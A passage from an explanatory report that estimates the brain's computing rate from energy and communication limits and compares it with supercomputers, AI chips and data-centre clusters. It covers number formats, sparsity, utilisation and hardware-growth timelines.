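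One can also argue for a smaller energy budget. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses the same energy per bit but counts only the 3.66 watts it attributes to electrical spiking in the cortex, which gives 1.2 × 10^21 erasures per second. The formula is also a simplification. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), it applies to a system with two equally likely states and a single heat bath, and other conditions need other formulas.

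### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one, so a computer that doesn't save its inputs loses at least one number's worth of bits. Real circuits lose more, because they also discard intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient of the digital multipliers studied erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. The ceiling on B therefore depends on the price one sets for a FLOP:

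| Assumed cost of one FLOP | Ceiling on B (FLOP/s) | Brains in 1 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 erased bit | 6.7 × 10^21 | 0.00015 |
| 8 erased bits (8-bit numbers, inputs discarded) | 8 × 10^20 | 0.001 |
| 512 erased bits (8-bit digital multiplication) | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| 10 molecules of ATP | 2 × 10^19 | 0.05 |

The last row comes from Christiano and is based on the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second.

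None of these ceilings follows from physics alone, because a computation doesn't have to erase information. If a machine adds 23 to 58 and keeps both the 81 and the 23, it can still recover the 58. In theory, any program can run in reversible steps like this with modestly more time and memory. Finding the two prime factors of a large number would take many FLOPs but wouldn't have to erase any bits, since multiplying the factors gives back the original number. A brain that worked reversibly could therefore do more computation than the number of bits it has the energy to erase would suggest.

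To get from erasures to FLOP/s, Carlsmith therefore also has to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. Riedel and the physicist Jared Kaplan both expected something like this to be true. Riedel reasoned that perception consists largely of throwing information away, since the brain has to turn the trillions of photons that enter the eye into a decision such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, Kaplan called the resulting limit a very reasonable loose upper bound. But Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some of the brain's processes might come close to being reversible.

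The better argument against a reversible brain is that its hardware wastes too much energy. Reversible computing requires parts that waste almost none, and engineers are far from building them. A V100 chip uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum for each FLOP. The brain wastes energy because it is warm and noisy and relies on molecules drifting across gaps. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times k_B T.

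Carlsmith found this persuasive but noted that it makes Landauer's principle almost irrelevant. Someone who already believes that each useful operation in the brain uses far more than the minimum energy can estimate FLOP/s directly from the brain's power use, without giving that minimum any special status. For this reason, and because the link between erasures and FLOPs rests on expert judgement, he does not call the method airtight. It is still much of the reason he thinks B is unlikely to exceed 10^21.

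### How far below the ceiling the brain may be

The ceiling assumes that the brain uses all its energy to erase bits, at the minimum of 0.69 k_B T per bit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the actual energy needed to send one bit through a synapse at about 10^5 k_B T, and to store one there during learning at about 5 × 10^6 k_B T.

In 1989, Merkle based his estimate on the energy the brain actually uses to send signals. A spike travels along an insulated axon by jumping between gaps in the insulation, and he estimated that each jump takes 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts would power 2 × 10^15 jumps a second, which he took to be roughly the number of synaptic operations. The Landauer figure is over three million times higher.

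Sandberg found a much larger gap by asking how much information neurons lose. In one simple model, a network loses about one bit for every spike. If each of 10^11 neurons fires once a second, the brain erases 10^11 bits a second, which takes at least about 3 × 10^-10 watts. He called this a very weak bound, and it does little to constrain B, since working out when a neuron should spike can take thousands of FLOPs even if the spike conveys one bit.

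*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. It multiplies its figure of 6.24 exaFLOPS by 128 erased bits per FLOP, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, and compares this with the 3 watts or so that it allots to computing and communication. But the 6.24 exaFLOPS depends on neurons distinguishing moments a Planck time apart. With a B of 10^15, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.0004 watts, and the brain is about 8,000 times above it. (The idea that the brain is near the limit has come up in online debate as well, and the forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes it.)

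### Where the cortex spends its energy

The brain uses much of its energy to move signals from place to place. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated this energy from the energy used for computation. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. Both figures are for energy in ATP, whereas the usual figure of 20 watts is for the glucose that the whole brain burns.

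If the cortex uses only that 0.1 watts for computing, it could erase at most about 3 × 10^19 bits a second, some 200 times fewer than the ceiling for the whole brain. Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. If that ideal is Landauer's minimum, 0.1 watts is enough for roughly 3 × 10^11 bits a second, which is not far from Sandberg's figure. These results depend on which activity is counted as computing and which as communicating. They are also measured in bits of information, which have no fixed conversion to FLOPs.

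Computers have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much, to fetch them from memory. So a FLOP/s rating leaves out communication, which uses most of the energy in the cortex and often in a computer too.

### Counting traffic instead of arithmetic

Supercomputer engineers have a benchmark for internal communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The test builds a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. It then follows the edges outwards from each of 64 starting points until it has reached every point it can. This takes almost no arithmetic, but the next point may be anywhere in the machine's memory, so the score mainly reflects how fast the machine moves information.

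AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as points, synapses as edges and the arrival of a spike as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, the American supercomputer that held the record in November 2014, reached about 0.24 × 10^14 traversed edges per second, already within the range estimated for a human brain.

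To turn traffic into arithmetic, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses the scores of eight supercomputers, which averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for each teraFLOPS. A brain with the same balance would perform about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and 1 exaFLOPS would equal between 100 brains and about three. (The page itself prints 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16, because its footnote divides by the median of 1.9 instead of the mean.)

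TEPS is less independent of other estimates than it looks, although AI Impacts recommends it as a relatively independent check on them. The TEPS estimate for the brain multiplies synapses by firing rate, which gives the same count of synaptic events that most estimates of B begin with. Only the conversion to FLOPS differs. It uses a ratio of 1.7 billion TEPS per teraFLOPS, which reflects how people built supercomputers. That ratio means about 590 FLOP per edge, and therefore per synaptic event, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100.

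There is little reason to expect brains to share that ratio, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether they do. Engineers created the benchmark because they thought supercomputers had too much arithmetic capacity for the speed at which they could move data. Each point in the benchmark's graph also has only about 32 connections, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. If most of the brain's connections are local, its traffic may be easier for a computer to handle than that of a random graph of the same size.

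The problem is clearer with current AI chips. Their exaFLOPS ratings often count operations on low-precision numbers, and Research & Development World warns against comparing them with a supercomputer's. Suppose a new chip performs ten times as many FLOP/s as an old one but moves data no faster. Applying the new chip's ratio of FLOP/s to data movement to the brain would raise B tenfold, even though the brain had not changed. Christiano told Carlsmith that the balance between communication and computation in computers has shifted over time.

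### One chip, four answers

Christiano's own version does not use the benchmark. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, he suggests that communication in the brain may be easier to estimate than computation. If a brain and a chip are about equal in one resource, the best guess without further evidence is that they are about equal in the others. Carlsmith compares this to judging a cook's cheesecake filling by the crust. He compared the brain with a V100 chip using Christiano's rough bandwidth figures, which Carlsmith had not checked. The last column of the table multiplies the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s by the brain-to-chip ratio for each resource.

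| Resource | V100 | Brain | Implied B (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The answers span seven orders of magnitude. By these figures the brain has far more memory than a V100 and far less bandwidth, so the chip's balance of resources is a poor guide to the brain's. Carlsmith thought the approach was worth developing, perhaps by modelling the evolutionary trade-offs between wiring and computing, but he did not rely much on the numbers.

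### "An exaFLOPS on 20 watts"

People often describe the brain as an exaFLOPS machine that runs on 20 watts, usually to show how wasteful computers are. The 20-watt figure is accurate to within about a factor of two. The exaFLOPS figure is one of many candidate values of B, and it has at least two likely sources. One is the entry for spiking networks in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Another is the median of the published estimates that AI Impacts had collected by 2015, which Sandberg reports was 10^18. That collection mixed different methods and different questions.

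The supercomputer's side of the comparison is a measurement. TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists El Capitan at 1.81 exaFLOPS and 29.7 megawatts, or about 16 megawatts for each exaFLOPS. Dividing by 20 watts makes the brain 820,000 times as efficient. With other values of B, the advantage changes in proportion:

| B (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP/s per watt | Advantage over El Capitan | Advantage over a V100 |
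|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 8 times | 1.5 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 820 times | 150 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 82,000 times | 15,000 times |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 820,000 times | 150,000 times |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 820 million times | 150 million times |

(El Capitan's rating is for 64-bit numbers and the V100's is for shorter ones, which explains part of the difference between the last two columns.)

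In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, a trillion times his figure for the brain, and concluded that thinking machines were a long way off. Sandberg responded that assuming a rate for the brain and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". He calculated that at 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for the computers then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is higher than most estimates of B. With a B of 10^15, the same computers would need 25 megawatts.

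## What an exaFLOPS rating says about a device or a cluster

El Capitan's 1.81 exaFLOPS is the rate at which it performed operations on 64-bit numbers in a test. The exaFLOPS rating of twenty Rubin chips is the rate at which they could perform operations on 4-bit numbers if data always arrived in time and many of the numbers were zero. The choice of rating can therefore change N, the number of brains, by a factor of hundreds, even when the assumptions about neurons stay the same.

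### Three scores for one supercomputer

TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese machine, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOPS, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak of 2.736, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

TOP500 also reports two other tests. HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem but does most of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits, then corrects the answer. HPCG solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, as many scientific programs do, so the machine spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The table gives all three scores in exaFLOPS.

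| Machine | HPL (64-bit) | HPL-MxP (mixed) | HPCG (data-heavy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 0.0220 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 0.0174 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 0.0141 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 0.0056 |

With a B of 10^15, El Capitan equals about 1,800 brains by the first test, 16,700 by the second and 17 by the third. The ranking of machines also depends on the test. LineShine is ahead of El Capitan on HPL but scores less than half as much on HPL-MxP, because it uses only general-purpose processors, without accelerators built for short numbers. B cancels when one compares two machines, but the ratio between them still depends on the kind of arithmetic.

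The spread is even wider for newer machines built for AI. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has over 4,000 AMD accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak as 0.317 exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 in 8-bit and 40 in 4-bit. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that it scored 0.221 exaFLOPS on HPL, which put it in 14th place in November. Lux could be called a 40 exaFLOPS machine, but the figure to compare with El Capitan's ranking is its HPL score, which is about 180 times smaller.

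### Shorter numbers

A chip can multiply numbers faster when they have fewer bits, because the circuits need fewer transistors and each number takes less time to move. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values. That is too coarse for simulating the weather, where rounding errors build up over millions of steps, but a trained neural network often still works with its parameters rounded to 4 bits. Shiller notes that models get worse at low precision, and that engineers increasingly use different formats in different parts of a system. He also doubts that there is a good general way to convert operations on one format into operations on another, since different formats suit different tasks.

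His table of AI chips shows how much a chip's rating depends on the number format. It lists Nvidia's B200 at 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers (FP4) and 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers (FP64). With a B of 10^15, the chip equals 18 brains in FP4 and 0.04 of a brain in FP64.

The manufacturer's figures mostly agree, with one important qualification. Nvidia rates a board with eight B200s at 144 petaFLOPS in FP4 with sparsity and 72 without, or 18 and 9 per chip. In FP64, the board reaches 296 teraFLOPS, which is 37 per chip. (Shiller's 40 matches Exxact's *NVIDIA Hopper Blackwell Comparison*, a computer seller's data sheet.) Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides to Lenovo's computers, gives both rates for each format:

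| Format | PetaFLOPS without sparsity | PetaFLOPS with sparsity | B200s needed for 1 exaFLOPS without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 9 | 18 | 111 |
| FP8 | 4.5 | 9 | 222 |
| FP16 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 444 |
| FP32 | 0.075 | – | about 13,000 |
| FP64 | 0.037 | – | about 27,000 |

(One petaFLOPS equals one brain when B is 10^15, so the middle columns also give the number of brains.)

Sparsity means that some of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's chips can use a pattern in which two out of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Multiplying by these zeros adds nothing to the result, so the chip skips those multiplications, but they are still included in the rating. Few models have this pattern unless their developers force parameters to zero and then train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. A model without the pattern runs at the dense rate, the rate without sparsity.

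Shiller's figures for FP4, FP8 and FP16 include operations the chip skips through sparsity, while his FP64 figure doesn't. This explains part of the gap between 18 brains in FP4 and 0.04 in FP64. Without sparsity, the B200 equals 9 brains in FP4, and the gap shrinks from a factor of about 490 to about 240.

Halving a sparse rating usually gives the dense one, according to a footnote on Nvidia's (2026) data sheet for a newer server. But some FP4 ratings are exceptions. The B300, the B200's successor, reaches 18 petaFLOPS with sparsity and 13.5 without. Nvidia rates the Rubin chip at 50 petaFLOPS for FP4 inference, which is a sparse figure, and 35 for FP4 training, which is dense. An exaFLOPS in FP4 therefore takes 20 Rubin chips at the sparse rating, but 29 if the model lacks the zeros that sparsity relies on. It takes 57 chips in FP8 and about 30,000 in ordinary FP64.

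Precision can even reverse the direction of progress. These are Nvidia's ratings for boards with eight chips from three successive designs:

| Chip | FP64, teraFLOPS | FP8 with sparsity, petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 540 | 32 |
| B200 | 296 | 72 |
| B300 | 10 | 72 |

The B300 is 98 per cent slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic but more than twice as fast at 8-bit. Nvidia made room for circuits that AI companies use by giving up ones that scientists use. An "8-bit" rating also needs to specify the number format, because the B300 board does 72 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point (FP8) operations a second but only 3 quadrillion on 8-bit integers.

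A wrong prefix can also inflate a rating a thousandfold. Exxact's table of Nvidia systems lists one rack of 72 chips at 3,240 petaFLOPS in FP64, which would make it about 50 per cent faster than LineShine. The correct figure is 3,240 teraFLOPS, or 45 teraFLOPS per chip.

The power needed for an exaFLOPS also varies widely. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine uses 42.2 megawatts. That is 19 megawatts for each exaFLOPS it reaches on HPL. The 222 B200s needed for 1 exaFLOPS in dense FP8 would fill 28 servers, which would use at most about 0.4 megawatts.

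The right format for a brain comparison depends on what B counts. Carlsmith's 10^15 assumes 8-bit numbers, so the closest match is FP8 without sparsity, which makes a B200 equal to 4.5 brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counted 16-bit operations, which a B200 performs at half its FP8 rate. Many older estimates of B don't specify a format, and a writer who divides a sparse FP4 rating by one of them is choosing the most flattering figure available.

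### Why a desktop machine uses so little of its rating

Even for the right number format, the rating is a maximum. A machine's actual speed depends on the program and on how fast data reaches the arithmetic units. A machine running a chatbot for one person falls especially far short of its rating.

A language model writes one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory, because the storage next to its arithmetic units is far too small to hold them. The rate at which the chip can read from memory therefore limits how fast the model can generate text.

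Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer about 15 centimetres square, is a good example. Nvidia rates it at up to 1 petaFLOPS in FP4, and a footnote to Nvidia's specifications adds that the rating is theoretical and uses sparsity. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 273 gigabytes per second. Suppose its owner runs a dense model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, which takes up 70 gigabytes:

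273 gigabytes per second / 70 gigabytes ≈ 3.9 tokens per second

At about two FLOP per parameter for each token, the machine performs:

3.9 × 2 × 70 × 10^9 ≈ 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s

That is 0.055 per cent of the Spark's 1 petaFLOPS rating. With a B of 10^15, the Spark equals one brain by its rating and about a two-thousandth of a brain by the work it does. Part of the difference comes from the format. If the Spark's dense FP8 rate is a quarter of its sparse FP4 rate, as it is for the B200, the dense FP8 rate is 0.25 petaFLOPS, and the model uses 0.2 per cent of that.

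Choosing a smaller model doesn't raise utilisation. A model half the size generates tokens twice as fast but needs half the arithmetic for each one, so the FLOP/s stay the same. For one user and 8-bit parameters, the machine performs about two FLOP for every byte it reads, whatever the model. Storing the parameters in 4 bits doubles that ratio, because each byte then holds two parameters, but the Spark would still use only about 0.1 per cent of its advertised petaFLOPS.

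Memory speed is therefore a better guide than FLOP/s to how fast a personal device will generate text. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, reads its memory at about 1,800 gigabytes per second. With a 20-gigabyte model, it could generate up to 90 tokens per second, and the Spark about 14. Notebookcheck reports that the Spark was no faster than the RTX 5090, or the cheaper 5080, in benchmarks. But the RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the 70-gigabyte model doesn't fit on it.

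One person can use more of the arithmetic capacity in several ways. When a model reads a long document, it can process many tokens together because the whole text is already available. A small model can predict the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in a single pass. A person can also run several AI agents on the same machine, so that the chip uses each parameter it fetches for all of them. A personal AI working on twenty tasks at once would run much closer to its rated speed than one answering a single question.

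### Serving many users at once

Data centres use the same technique, called batching. The chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for the next token of every user's text before fetching another. Extra users therefore add arithmetic but require hardly any additional reading of parameters.

A B200 reads its memory at 7.7 terabytes per second, so with the same 70-gigabyte model it could generate 110 tokens per second for one user. That uses about 0.3 per cent of its dense FP8 rate. If reading parameters were the only limit, it could serve about 290 users at that speed before its arithmetic units were fully used.

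The memory needed for users' conversations lowers the limit. To avoid processing the whole text again for every token, the model stores intermediate results for each token so far. A model built like Meta's Llama-3 70B would need about 0.16 megabytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The B200's 180 gigabytes of memory can hold the parameters and about 84 such conversations. The chip has to read all of this to generate each user's next token, so each user's speed falls to about 43 tokens per second.

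| | DGX Spark, one user | B200, one user | B200, 84 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 3.9 | 110 | 43 |
| Tokens per second in total | 3.9 | 110 | 3,600 |
| FLOP/s used | 5.5 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Share of dense FP8 rate | 0.2% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Brains by rating (B = 10^15) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Brains by FLOP/s used | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

These idealised figures ignore the arithmetic for comparing each token with earlier ones and the time that real software wastes. With shorter conversations, the chip could serve more people and use more of its rating. But the example shows why utilisation is so much higher in a data centre, and why its operator has to choose between serving more users and serving each one faster.

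Chip makers now present their products in terms of the trade-off between total output and speed for each user. Nvidia plots the tokens per second that a megawatt of hardware produces against the speed a single user sees, and ServeTheHome (2026) describes a similar chart from the company's Hot Chips talk on Rubin. A point on such a curve is a better guide to what people will get from the hardware than an exaFLOPS figure, though the curves in Nvidia's advertising are partly projections.

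Better software can also increase what a chip delivers without changing its rating. Nvidia says running the open model GPT-OSS-120B on its Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, costs about $0.02 per million tokens, a fifth of what it cost when the chips came out. It credits the improvement to better software and cites benchmarks by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. If that is right, hardware with the same rating in brain-equivalents produces roughly five times as much text per dollar as it did at launch.

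Training uses the arithmetic units even more fully, because it processes large amounts of existing text in parallel. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of peak when training Llama-3 405B. Power consumption is a poor substitute for such figures, because a chip also uses electricity while it waits for its memory. It averages 60 to 80 per cent of capacity in large AI data centres, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

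### Hardware at the end of 2026

The next table compares devices and systems by their peak rate on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, because no other single format covers everything from phones to clusters.

| Hardware | FLOP/s, 8-bit dense | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price | Brains at B = 10^15 | Brains at B = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 15 Pro, 2023) | 3.5 × 10^13 | 8 GB | about 51 GB/s | a few watts | $999 | 0.035 | 0.000035 |
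| AI laptop (Copilot+ minimum, 2024) | 4 × 10^13 | 16 GB | about 135 GB/s | tens of watts | from $999 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| Graphics card (RTX 5090) | about 8.4 × 10^14 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W | $1,999 | 0.84 | 0.00084 |
| Desktop AI computer (DGX Spark) | about 2.5 × 10^14 | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | 240 W | $3,999 | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Server (DGX B200, 8 chips) | 3.6 × 10^16 | 1.4 TB | 64 TB/s | 14.3 kW | no list price | 36 | 0.036 |
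| Rack (GB200 NVL72, 72 chips) | 3.6 × 10^17 | 13.5 TB | 576 TB/s | 86 kW for the chips | no list price | 360 | 0.36 |
| Newest rack (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 1.26 × 10^18 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | about 180 kW | no list price | 1,260 | 1.26 |
| Largest cluster (Colossus 2) | about 3 × 10^21 | about 120,000 TB | about 5 million TB/s | 1,246 MW | roughly $40 billion | 3 million | 3,000 |

The phone and the laptop are older models. Their rates count integer operations, so strictly they are not FLOP/s. The laptop row uses the minimum speed Microsoft set for the AI circuits in Copilot+ laptops, and the bandwidth of the first such models. Many laptops can run considerably faster when they also use their graphics processors.

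For the graphics card and the desktop computer, the table uses a quarter of the sparse FP4 rating, which assumes that they follow the same pattern as the B200. The graphics card's rating of 3.35 petaFLOPS and both prices come from a comment in the online discussion *Nvidia DGX Spark*, so they may be unreliable. The prices are also launch prices, and retail prices can be quite different. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* reports that the Spark's price rose by $1,000 before it went on sale.

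The Vera Rubin rack is the first single cabinet in the table to pass 1 exaFLOPS in this format. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out AI chips, gives its dense FP8 rate and notes that Nvidia still marks the specifications as preliminary. Nvidia expects 40,000 of the chips to run within 100 megawatts, so the rack's 72 chips would use 180 kilowatts. With a B of 10^18, the rack equals a little more than one brain, and it would use 9,000 times as much power as a human brain.

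The figures for Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, rest on more assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, which is about 2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits without sparsity. The whole site then has about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or half as much with 16-bit numbers. The table gives the memory and bandwidth the site would have if it contained only B200s, about 650,000 of them. As a check, that many B200s in Nvidia's servers would use about 1,170 megawatts, close to Epoch AI's figure for the site's power.

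The price in the table is a guess that assumes the same cost per megawatt as the slightly smaller site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $35 billion for that site.

Even the identity of the largest cluster can change within weeks. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second at 946. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a small error compared with the uncertainty in B. It also warns that a site may be running many separate jobs for different customers, so its 3 million brain-equivalents may never all be used on one problem.

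By this table, Colossus 2 can do as much arithmetic as about 3.5 million graphics cards or 12 million DGX Sparks. The Spark's makers call it a 1 petaFLOPS machine, so by advertised figures 3 million Sparks would seem to match the cluster. That is only a quarter as many, because the two ratings use different formats.

### Owned hardware and a share of remote hardware

Most people who use AI have little of this hardware at home. Five large American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). A person can own a machine, rent a whole remote chip or use a small share of a service, and each arrangement needs a different calculation.

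Owned hardware is the easiest to count because its whole rating is available to the owner at any moment. Someone with a DGX Spark has 0.25 of a brain-equivalent at a B of 10^15. The average over a day is much lower, since personal machines are idle most of the time. Shiller imagines a future in which everyone has a cutting-edge chip in their phone and uses it once every five or ten minutes. He expects data centres to keep their chips much busier, so they could do the vast majority of the useful work with only a fraction of the chips.

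A person who rents a whole chip can count its full rating too, but only for the hours of the rental. On 1 December 2026, Spheron charged $13.37 an hour for a B300, or $5.84 on terms that let it take the chip back at short notice. For the price of a Spark, one could rent a B300 for about 300 hours at the higher rate. The B300 has 18 times the Spark's dense FP8 rate, so the Spark would have to run flat out for about 5,400 hours, or seven and a half months, to match the total. For an owner who uses it an hour a day, that would take nearly 15 years. (This leaves out the Spark's electricity, and a buyer may have other reasons to own a machine, such as privacy.)

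Subscribers to a chat service share its chips, so each person's share can be calculated by dividing the hardware's rating by the number of people it is serving at that moment. This is better than counting the whole data centre for each subscriber, which would count the same hardware millions of times. If 84 people share a B200, each has 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s of its rating, or 0.054 of a brain-equivalent. That is about a fifth of what the owner of a Spark has. Yet the same 70-gigabyte model generates 43 tokens per second for each subscriber, eleven times the Spark's rate of just under four.

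The share also lasts only while the model is working for that person. Someone whose requests keep it busy for half an hour a day can call on 0.054 of a brain-equivalent at a given moment but averages about 0.001 over the day, because other people use the same hardware the rest of the time. If demand is spread evenly, the company needs only that average amount of hardware for each such customer.

Dividing a company's total computing power by its number of users would overstate how much computing power serves each user. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* cover all the chips that five leading developers use, including those for research and training, which may improve future models but aren't used to respond to current users.

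A total can still help show whether a claim about personal AI is plausible. ITPro reports that in November 2026 the 96 large sites in Epoch AI's data had the computing power of 15.8 million H100s, or about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, roughly a ninth of the rating of the phone in the table. Reserving 1 exaFLOPS for each of a billion people would take 10^27 FLOP/s, about 30,000 times what these sites have. If each person used it for only one minute a day, with use spread evenly through the day, the total would fall to 7 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or 22 times what the sites have.

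## Timelines that compare personal and frontier hardware

Nobody can yet reserve an exaFLOPS for every person, so claims about personal AI of that size usually carry a date. Three numbers produce the date. The forecaster takes a starting rating R for the hardware, assumes that the rating multiplies by a factor g every year, and draws the brain as a horizontal line at B. The hardware crosses the line after t years:

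R × g^t = B, so t = ln(B/R) / ln(g)

A hypothetical buyer pays $1,999 for an RTX 5090 graphics card at the start of 2025 and later replaces it with whatever card the same money buys. The first card performs about 8.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers without sparsity. The table shows when the buyer would own one brain-equivalent if performance per dollar grows by 30 or 49 per cent a year.

| B (FLOP/s) | Crossing at 30% a year | Crossing at 49% a year |
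|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 10^16 | 2034 | 2031 |
| 10^17 | 2043 | 2037 |
| 10^18 | 2052 | 2042 |
| 10^21 | 2078 | 2060 |

The row for 10^18 also gives the year the card reaches 1 exaFLOPS. That date depends only on prices and chips. The forecaster needs B only to say how many brains the card equals, such as one or a thousand.

### How far the choice of B moves the date

If two forecasters agree about the hardware and disagree about the brain, the starting rating drops out when one subtracts their dates:

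Change in crossing date = ln(B2/B1) / ln(g)

The faster hardware improves, the fewer years a disagreement about B shifts the timeline. The next table gives the shift in years for three sizes of disagreement. The last column uses a disagreement as wide as Carlsmith's full range from synapse counting, 10^13 to 10^17.

| Yearly growth | What has grown at about this rate | B 10 times higher | B 1,000 times higher | B 10,000 times higher |
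|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | chip performance per dollar, older estimate | 8.8 | 26 | 35 |
| 1.49 times | chip performance per dollar, newer estimate | 5.8 | 17 | 23 |
| 2 times | computer performance in the late 1990s | 3.3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2.5 times | leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 5 times | computation used to train frontier language models | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

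A timeline for something a person buys needs one of the first two rates. Shiller puts the improvement in performance per dollar at about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Across that interval, raising B a thousandfold delays the crossing by 14 to 22 years.

The newer estimate is based on chips such as Nvidia's P100, from 2016, and GB300. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much. Epoch AI measures this performance in bit-operations, which give more weight to operations on longer numbers, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers gains nothing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) also avoids crediting chips for using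 shorter numbers, by counting only 32-bit operations. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit rating with a new chip's sparse 4-bit rating gives much faster growth and an earlier crossing date.

For the largest machines, the rate of 2.5 times a year still looks about right, or perhaps low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports the same rate for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The largest sites may be growing faster. Colossus 2 has about 15 times the computing power that the first Colossus had in mid-2024, which is more than a tripling each year, though this compares only two sites with the same owner.

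### The gap between a person and a cluster

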